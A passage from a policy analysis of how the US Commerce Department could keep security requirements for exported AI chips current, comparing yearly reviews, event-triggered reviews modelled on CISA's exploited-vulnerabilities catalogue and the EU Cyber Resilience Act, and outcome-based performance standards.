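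Nvidia then designed the H20, which computed much more slowly but had very fast memory. The fast memory made it well suited to running trained AI models, and the thresholds did not cover memory speed. The government began requiring licences for it in April 2025, over a year after Nvidia started selling it in China.

No statute required Commerce to review these thresholds every year, though Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said in 2023 that she expected to update them at least annually. Nvidia announced the A800, so Commerce noticed it without an annual review. A smuggler would not announce a copied key, so Commerce would find it harder to notice problems with chip security mechanisms than with thresholds.

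This record is the closest precedent for the chip bill, because the same department is in charge and the subject is nearly the same. The main difference is that computer makers lost sales for every month an old threshold stayed in place, so they pressed hard for each review to end in a decision, whereas chip designers gain from delay because a new security mechanism would cost them money. Chip designers are also effective lobbyists. Eastland reported that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, to strip another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence package.

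Commerce could raise a threshold by changing one number, but a new mechanism takes engineering work, so Commerce is unlikely to add mechanisms as readily as it once raised thresholds. A recommendation to relax or drop a mechanism might well lead to action much sooner than a recommendation to add one.

### What makes a review end in a decision

A deadline for review does little if the law sets no deadline for a decision. The Clean Water Act has both kinds. EPA must review an industry's existing discharge limits by a set date and revise them if appropriate, but for an industry newly listed in its plan, it must issue limits within three years of publishing the plan. When EPA listed the construction industry and then issued no limits, environmental groups sued, and the Ninth Circuit treated the three-year deadline as enforceable in court in *NRDC v. EPA* (2008). EPA issued the limits in 2009,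 though it later withdrew the main numerical one. For the seven industries with old limits, the groups won only reconsideration of whether to revise them.

Another way to force a decision is to make something happen automatically if nobody acts. The Regulatory Flexibility Act has long required federal agencies to plan periodic reviews of rules that weigh heavily on small businesses, but agencies face no penalty for ignoring it. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours lighter regulation, reports that in ten years the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalised only three regulations in response to such reviews. The department estimated that 85% of its regulations from before 1990 had never been edited.

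HHS tried to fix this with *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2021), a rule that would have made many of the department's regulations expire unless it reviewed them in time. A new administration withdrew the rule in 2022 before it took effect, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked. The obvious danger was that a busy department would accidentally let useful regulations expire.

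If the requirement for security mechanisms in chips expired, smugglers would gain every time Commerce missed a review deadline. If only the approval of a particular mechanism expired, exporters could not keep relying on it. They would press Commerce to finish the review and either renew the approval or name a replacement, much as the industry pressed for decisions on the computer thresholds. Commerce would probably still postpone some expiry dates, as the card industry has done for payment terminals, but it would have to do so openly.

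A requirement to give reasons works only if someone can reject bad ones. The President had to justify each new computer threshold to Congress, and EPA had to justify leaving its limits unchanged. Both gave poor reasons, but only EPA faced a court that could send its decision back. Under the chip bill, Commerce would give its reasons to congressional committees, which can hold hearings and delay funding but seldom have time to follow up on a technical report.

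Petitions from outsiders can make an agency consider something it has missed, but they are much more useful when the agency has a deadline to answer. Anyone can ask EPA to revise a limit and can sue if it refuses, but Judge Bea noted in his dissent that EPA can take many years to reply. In January 2023, the agency was still considering a 2019 petition about organic chemicals, one of the seven industries in the lawsuit.

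EPA told the Ninth Circuit that it could not afford to revise every outdated limit, and the court accepted that lack of money is, in general, a legitimate reason not to. If Congress underfunds the chip review, Commerce will be able to give the same reason truthfully.

The June 2026 amendment contains some of these features only in part.

| Feature | In the June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|
| Deadline for a decision | Partly: assessments and reports have due dates, but adoption is optional |
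| Default if nobody acts | No: existing requirements simply continue |
| Reasons for inaction | Partly: Commerce reports its findings to Congress, without ordinary court review |
| Outside petitions | No: the public can comment each year, but the general right to petition for a rule does not apply |
| Funding | No: the amendment authorises no money |

Commerce could supply most of what is missing on its own. It could promise that, within six months of each assessment, it will either propose each enhancement it found appropriate or publish its reasons for not doing so. It could also invite petitions about weaknesses in existing mechanisms and promise to answer them within 90 days. These promises would not bind a later Secretary, but breaking one would be more embarrassing than quietly leaving an optional power unused.

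### How often to review

The best general advice on timing comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work and suggests improvements. Its Recommendation 2021-2, on periodic review, published in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), is not binding. ACUS does not claim that every rule needs regular review, and it warns that reviews take time from other work and leave people unsure whether a rule will last.

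ACUS lists seven factors to consider when choosing a review interval. The comments on chips are judgements based on the bill and the market described above.

| Factor | Effect on the interval | For chip security mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of technical change | Faster change, shorter interval | Very fast |
| Uncertainty about the original estimates | More uncertainty, shorter interval | High, since nobody has run such a mandate |
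| Changes in the underlying law | More changes, shorter interval | New law, possibly followed by others |
| Complaints, petitions and new evidence | More of them, shorter interval | Likely to be many |
| Difficulty in carrying out the rule | More difficulty, shorter interval | Unknown until the rule takes effect |
| Cost of the review | Higher cost, longer interval | A few million dollars |
| Reliance on the existing rule | More reliance, longer interval | High for circuits, low for firmware and audits |

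Most of these favour short intervals. *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), by the researchers whose study informed the recommendation, makes the same trade-off. It argues that reviews should be more frequent when circumstances change quickly and less frequent when each review costs more.

A simple model puts numbers on that. Suppose a review costs *C* and brings the rule fully up to date. Afterwards the yearly harm from an outdated rule starts at zero and grows by *D* each year. If reviews are *T* years apart, the average yearly harm is *D* × *T* ÷ 2 and the average yearly cost of reviews is *C* ÷ *T*. Their sum is lowest when:

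*T* = √(2 × *C* ÷ *D*)

If a review costs $3.3 million, as roughly estimated above, a yearly interval is best when the harm grows by $6.6 million a year. The harm has to grow four times as fast to justify halving the interval, so reviews should come every two years if it grows by $1.65 million a year and every six months if it grows by $26.4 million.

If keeping one chip out of China is worth $10,000, then $6.6 million is the value of keeping out 660 chips. A single large smuggled shipment can contain many more, so yearly reviews look easy to justify while the technology is new. However, the model assumes that every review leads to an update. A review that doesn't lead to one costs $3.3 million while the harm keeps growing, and holding such reviews more often would only waste more money.

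ACUS also suggests fixing only the date of the first review and setting each later date during the review before it. Commerce might then review a disputed location check again after six months but wait two years to review on-site audits again. The bill does not allow the longer gaps during its four required reviews, but it does not prohibit extra reviews between them.

ACUS points out that officials who review the same rule every time build expertise, while new reviewers bring more objectivity, and it suggests that agencies can use both. Commerce could keep two engineers throughout and bring in a different outside laboratory each year, so that an early misjudgement would be less likely to go uncorrected through all four reviews. ACUS also recommends that agencies publish the data behind a review in a form that lets outsiders rerun the analysis. Much of Commerce's evidence would be confidential,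 but it could publish false-alarm rates and test methods without helping smugglers much.

The advice about choosing the next date would matter most in December 2031, when the last required report is due. Commerce could use that report to announce a fifth review under its general powers and schedule it based on how fast attacks were appearing at the time.

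## Reviews triggered by events and rules based on outcomes

Commerce could combine the yearly review with either of two other ways to keep a technical rule up to date. In an event-triggered review, an agency must re-examine a rule when a specified event occurs, such as the publication of an attack. An outcome-based requirement, which regulators usually call a performance standard, specifies the result a company must show but not the mechanism, so companies can change mechanisms without waiting for a new rule.

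### Signals that could start a review

Tampering reports are the most obvious signal, but they work as a trigger only if companies are required to file them. Huizenga's amendment leaves Commerce to decide whether companies must report failed checks and any evidence that someone tried to disable or spoof a mechanism. The March 2026 committee version would have compelled chip manufacturers to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable. The trigger also needs a threshold. In the earlier example, a check on 100,000 chips produced 999 false alarms, so counting every failed check would set off reviews constantly. Five confirmed cases of tampering at unrelated companies within three months would be a more useful signal.

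Commerce could start a review whenever a laboratory estimates that a smuggler could repeat a published attack for less than $10,000 a chip, the hypothetical profit per diverted chip used earlier. A dollar threshold would suit export controls better than the usual severity scores, which measure harm to a computer's user. The laboratory's estimate could be rough, since the review would refine it.

A seizure of smuggled chips doesn't by itself show whether the location check failed. Suppose investigators seize 500 GPUs that have been running in China. If the check had already flagged them, it worked, but if they had been passing it all along, it failed, and one confirmed case should be enough to start a review. To find out which happened, BIS would have to match the serial numbers with its own records, so this trigger depends on the register of exported chips, which the amendment leaves optional.

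### The US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

The federal government already uses a trigger of this kind for its own computers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used. When CISA adds a flaw, those agencies must repair it by a deadline. A standing directive sets the deadlines in advance, so nobody has to write a new rule for each flaw.

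CISA chose exploitation as the trigger because most flaws are never exploited. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalogue, attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. Of those, they used 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced the old directive with BOD 26-04. To determine the deadline, agencies now consider the catalogue as well as whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives them partial or total control. The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

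| Reachable from the internet | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if not in the catalogue | Deadline if in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
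| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA had already begun to move faster by October, when it gave agencies until the 29th to repair critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that hackers were actively exploiting the flaws. DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026) reported that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. CISA did not have to measure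 the damage before it acted, which is one of the main advantages of a trigger.

The results under the 2021 directive look good, though the figures are CISA's own. SecurityWeek reported that the share of catalogued flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, compared with 31% for local governments and critical infrastructure, which the directive did not bind. The directive probably does not explain the whole difference, since federal agencies may have had more money and staff than a small town. The Record reported that catalogued flaws took nine fewer days to repair on average than other flaws, and 36 fewer on internet-facing machines.

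Publishing the list is much less effective without a duty to act on it. Organisations in general fully repaired only 26% of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median repair took 43 days, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

A trigger that fires often can also overwhelm the people who have to respond. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions to the catalogue in 2026 up to 27 November, almost one a day, compared with 224 in 2025. AI chips should produce far fewer triggering events. If researchers published four relevant attacks a year and each review took three staff-months, BIS would need one extra employee, at about $240,000 a year based on the budget office's average cost per employee.

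ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that CISA will also reassess the repair deadlines every fiscal year. CISA uses the catalogue to deal with individual flaws as they appear and the yearly review to check whether the deadlines still make sense. The same arrangement would suit chip security mechanisms.

### The EU's duty to report

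Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, two kinds of event trigger a report to the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in products they sell in the EU, and severe incidents that affect those products' security. An attacker taking over the channel that delivers a manufacturer's security updates would be a severe incident.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
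|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The deadlines in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) are for reports, not repairs. For a vulnerability, the countdown to the final deadline starts only once the manufacturer has a fix or workaround.

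The manufacturer files each report once, through an online platform, and a national response team forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time but may receive only part of the information in exceptional cases, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Commerce would need a similar exception for attacks that have no fix yet. The EU duty also covers products already on the market, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, so it reaches installed hardware that a rule on new exports would miss. The duty was less than three months old in early December 2026, too new to judge by its results.

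Commerce could copy the deadlines more safely than the definitions. According to Mondaq, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone exploited it without the system owner's permission. A smuggler who copies the key from a diverted GPU usually owns the GPU, so the attack would probably not count. A newly found flaw that nobody has exploited does not trigger a report either.

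The American catalogue has a similar gap. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026), CISA says attackers inside a network often rely on valid credentials and weak settings instead of product flaws, and that agencies need other defences against them. A copied signing key is a valid credential, so the server that checks it receives what looks like an ordinary reply from a chip in good order.

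For AI chips, publication of an attack would be a better trigger for a review than exploitation. CISA learns about exploitation largely because victims notice it and want help, but a smuggler has good reason to keep a successful attack secret. The main argument for waiting until a flaw is exploited is that most flaws never are, but that argument is weaker when there are only a few attacks a year to consider.

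### How the open category could admit a new technique

Huizenga's amendment covers audits, written attestations, timed location checks, and any other mechanism or combination of mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce determines can "verifiably demonstrate with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

Commerce could write its first rule to let exporters use any mechanism that passes a published test. A company with a new technique would have a laboratory run the test and send the results to Commerce. If the Secretary found the results good enough, exporters could use the technique from that day without an amendment to the rule. If the rule instead named three approved products, every replacement would need an amendment.

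The primary requirement is limited to techniques that were feasible on the date of enactment. On a strict reading, Commerce could accept a new combination of 2026 techniques but not a technique that engineers first made workable in 2029. The enhancement clause may offer a way around this limit. After an annual review, Commerce could adopt a single enhancement that specifies the required result and accepts any mechanism that passes the test. Commerce could then keep accepting new techniques under that rule after the clause had expired. A chip company might object that the clause covers only mechanisms identified in a review, which cannot include those not yet invented.

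The open category is also narrow, because the outcome it states concerns only a chip's destination. Eastland quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that exported chips should be tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". A mechanism that identified only the country would satisfy the category but miss a chip that an unapproved company was using in Malaysia. Companies work towards the outcome stated in the rule, so Commerce would have to cover unapproved users separately.

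### Why "significant confidence" needs a test

Suppose again that smugglers have diverted 100 of 100,000 exported chips. Without checking anything, an inspector can be 99.9% confident that a randomly chosen chip has not been diverted. If the chip passes a check that misses half the diverted chips, that confidence rises to about 99.95%. A useless mechanism would therefore meet a standard of "99% confident", and even a much higher threshold would hardly distinguish a good mechanism from a bad one.

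Commerce should instead set the share of diverted chips that a mechanism must catch. A workable test might require it to catch 90% of them within 30 days and wrongly flag no more than one chip in a thousand. The test would also have to describe the attacker, for instance someone who owns the server, can take it apart and will spend up to $10,000 a chip.

Testing the 90% figure requires moving relatively few chips. If testers move 29 chips with the owners' consent and the check detects every move, they can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of such moves (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%). If it misses one, they need 46 moves in total, with no other misses. However many chips they move, the result applies only to moves like those in the test, so a laboratory also has to attack the mechanism as a smuggler would.

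The three named mechanisms do not have to meet the "significant confidence" standard, though the primary requirement still calls for reliable verification. So a new technique could face a harder test than an audit that gives weeks of notice. Commerce should apply the same test to all four categories, which would also give it grounds to drop an old mechanism that fails.

### Gamed triggers, hasty rules and slow decline

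Companies can avoid triggering a review by not looking for the event. If five confirmed cases of tampering start a costly review, an exporter has a reason to record the fifth as a repair fault. Rivals could try to trigger reviews by reporting weak evidence against each other's chips. Officials can also avoid a review by never deciding that the event has happened.

Events are harder to hide when the signals come from several independent sources. An exporter can hide a tampering report, but not a conference paper or a seizure by customs officers. It also helps if the body that decides whether an event has occurred doesn't have to do the work that follows. CISA decides which flaws go into the catalogue, but other agencies do most of the repairs, so CISA would save itself little work by leaving a flaw out. BIS would have to do both jobs, but it could hand the decision to an outside laboratory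 and pay the same fee whatever the laboratory decides.

A rushed rule could break honest customers' machines or demand something nobody can supply. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that a three-day deadline assumes a patch exists. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue section at CISA, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline. Chris Butera, a CISA official, told reporters when the directive was released that CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because it thought agencies could meet the longer deadline. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and about 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

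The chip rules could avoid most of this danger by applying the short deadline to a decision rather than to a new mechanism. Commerce might have 60 days after an event to order extra inspections, require a firmware update by a realistic date, or explain why it will do nothing. Any requirement for a new circuit would wait until the next annual review.

Triggers are more likely to miss a gradual fall in the cost of an attack. Suppose an attack costs $30,000 a chip and gets 30% cheaper every year as equipment improves. It costs $21,000 after one year, $14,700 after two, about $10,300 after three and $7,200 after four. During the fourth year it becomes profitable for a smuggler who earns an extra $10,000 a chip, but no publication marks the change. Only someone who repeats the old estimate will notice, which is a good reason to keep scheduled reviews alongside any trigger.

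### When the failure is hidden

Outcome-based rules have an older literature, and much of it concerns measurement. Cary Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead argued in *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) that such rules let companies find cheaper solutions and adopt new technology, but depend on the regulator's ability to specify and measure the result. Chip diversion is hard to measure because the companies that do it try to hide it.

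Even a measurable outcome can mislead. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and to control their emissions fully only while it was running, a case examined in Coglianese and Nash's *The Law of the Test* (2017). On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers exposed the problem by measuring cars in ordinary driving. Commerce could similarly test the location check on chips by moving some of them, with their owners' consent, without telling the people who run the check.

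New Zealand's building code from the early 1990s required buildings to keep water out but gave builders wide freedom in how to do it. Some used new kinds of cladding that trapped water inside the walls, where timber rotted out of sight for years. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), Peter May blamed much of this on weak accountability for results. The chip rules should therefore require a company that wins approval for a mechanism to keep testing it and to pay for the tests.

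*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Coglianese and David Lazer, describes another option for outcomes that nobody can measure well, which is to require companies to plan for a risk and monitor it themselves. The bill's written attestations resemble this, since the American company must certify continuous control over its chips. This approach is reasonable for a large cloud company with a reputation to lose, but it would not work for a smuggler's front company, which could write an excellent plan and not follow it.

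### One attack under three designs

Suppose that on 15 March 2029 researchers publish a way to extract the signing key from a widely exported GPU for $3,000 a chip. New firmware can block the attack but takes six months to test and deploy. Until then, unannounced inspections are the best protection.

With only a yearly review, nobody has to act until December 2029. If Commerce then moves quickly, it orders inspections that month and requires the firmware from June 2030. If it takes the full two years the amendment allows, the firmware requirement takes effect in December 2031, 33 months after publication.

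If an event can also trigger a review, the chip designer has 72 hours to report the attack to Commerce, and Commerce has 60 days from publication to decide how to respond. Commerce orders inspections in mid-May 2029 and requires the firmware from mid-November. In the December review, it checks whether the response worked and considers a better circuit. Commerce could add such a trigger under the June 2026 text, which does not prevent extra reviews.

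Under an outcome-based rule, exporters must respond because the attack casts doubt on the evidence that the mechanism works. They have 90 days, until mid-June 2029, to show that the mechanism still passes the test or to switch to another. Most would accept inspections at first and install the firmware when it was ready.

| | Yearly review only | Yearly review plus trigger | Outcome-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
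| Who must act first | Commerce | The chip designer, then Commerce | The exporter |
| First protection for new exports | December 2029 | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Chips shipped before then, at 20,000 a month | 180,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Firmware required from | June 2030 at best | November 2029 | No set date; the exporter chooses |
| If nobody acts | Exports continue lawfully | Exports continue lawfully | Exports become unlawful, if Commerce notices |

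The trigger gives the earliest protection, but only if Commerce meets its deadline. The outcome-based rule is slightly slower but has the better default, because exporters lose the right to ship if they do nothing. An exporter might pay a laboratory to declare the attack impractical, so Commerce would need the final say on whether a mechanism still passed. A rule could also combine the two, so that the 90 days start automatically when an attack is published.

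All three designs do much worse if the attack stays secret. Suppose a smuggler discovers it in March 2029 and investigators first find diverted chips that are still passing the location check in February 2031. The trigger would produce a decision by April 2031, the outcome-based rule would make exporters respond by May, and the yearly review would reach the problem in December. Under every design, the smuggler would have been able to use the attack for more than two years before the response. An inspector counting the servers in Malaysia could have found the gap in 2029, because the count does not depend on the key.
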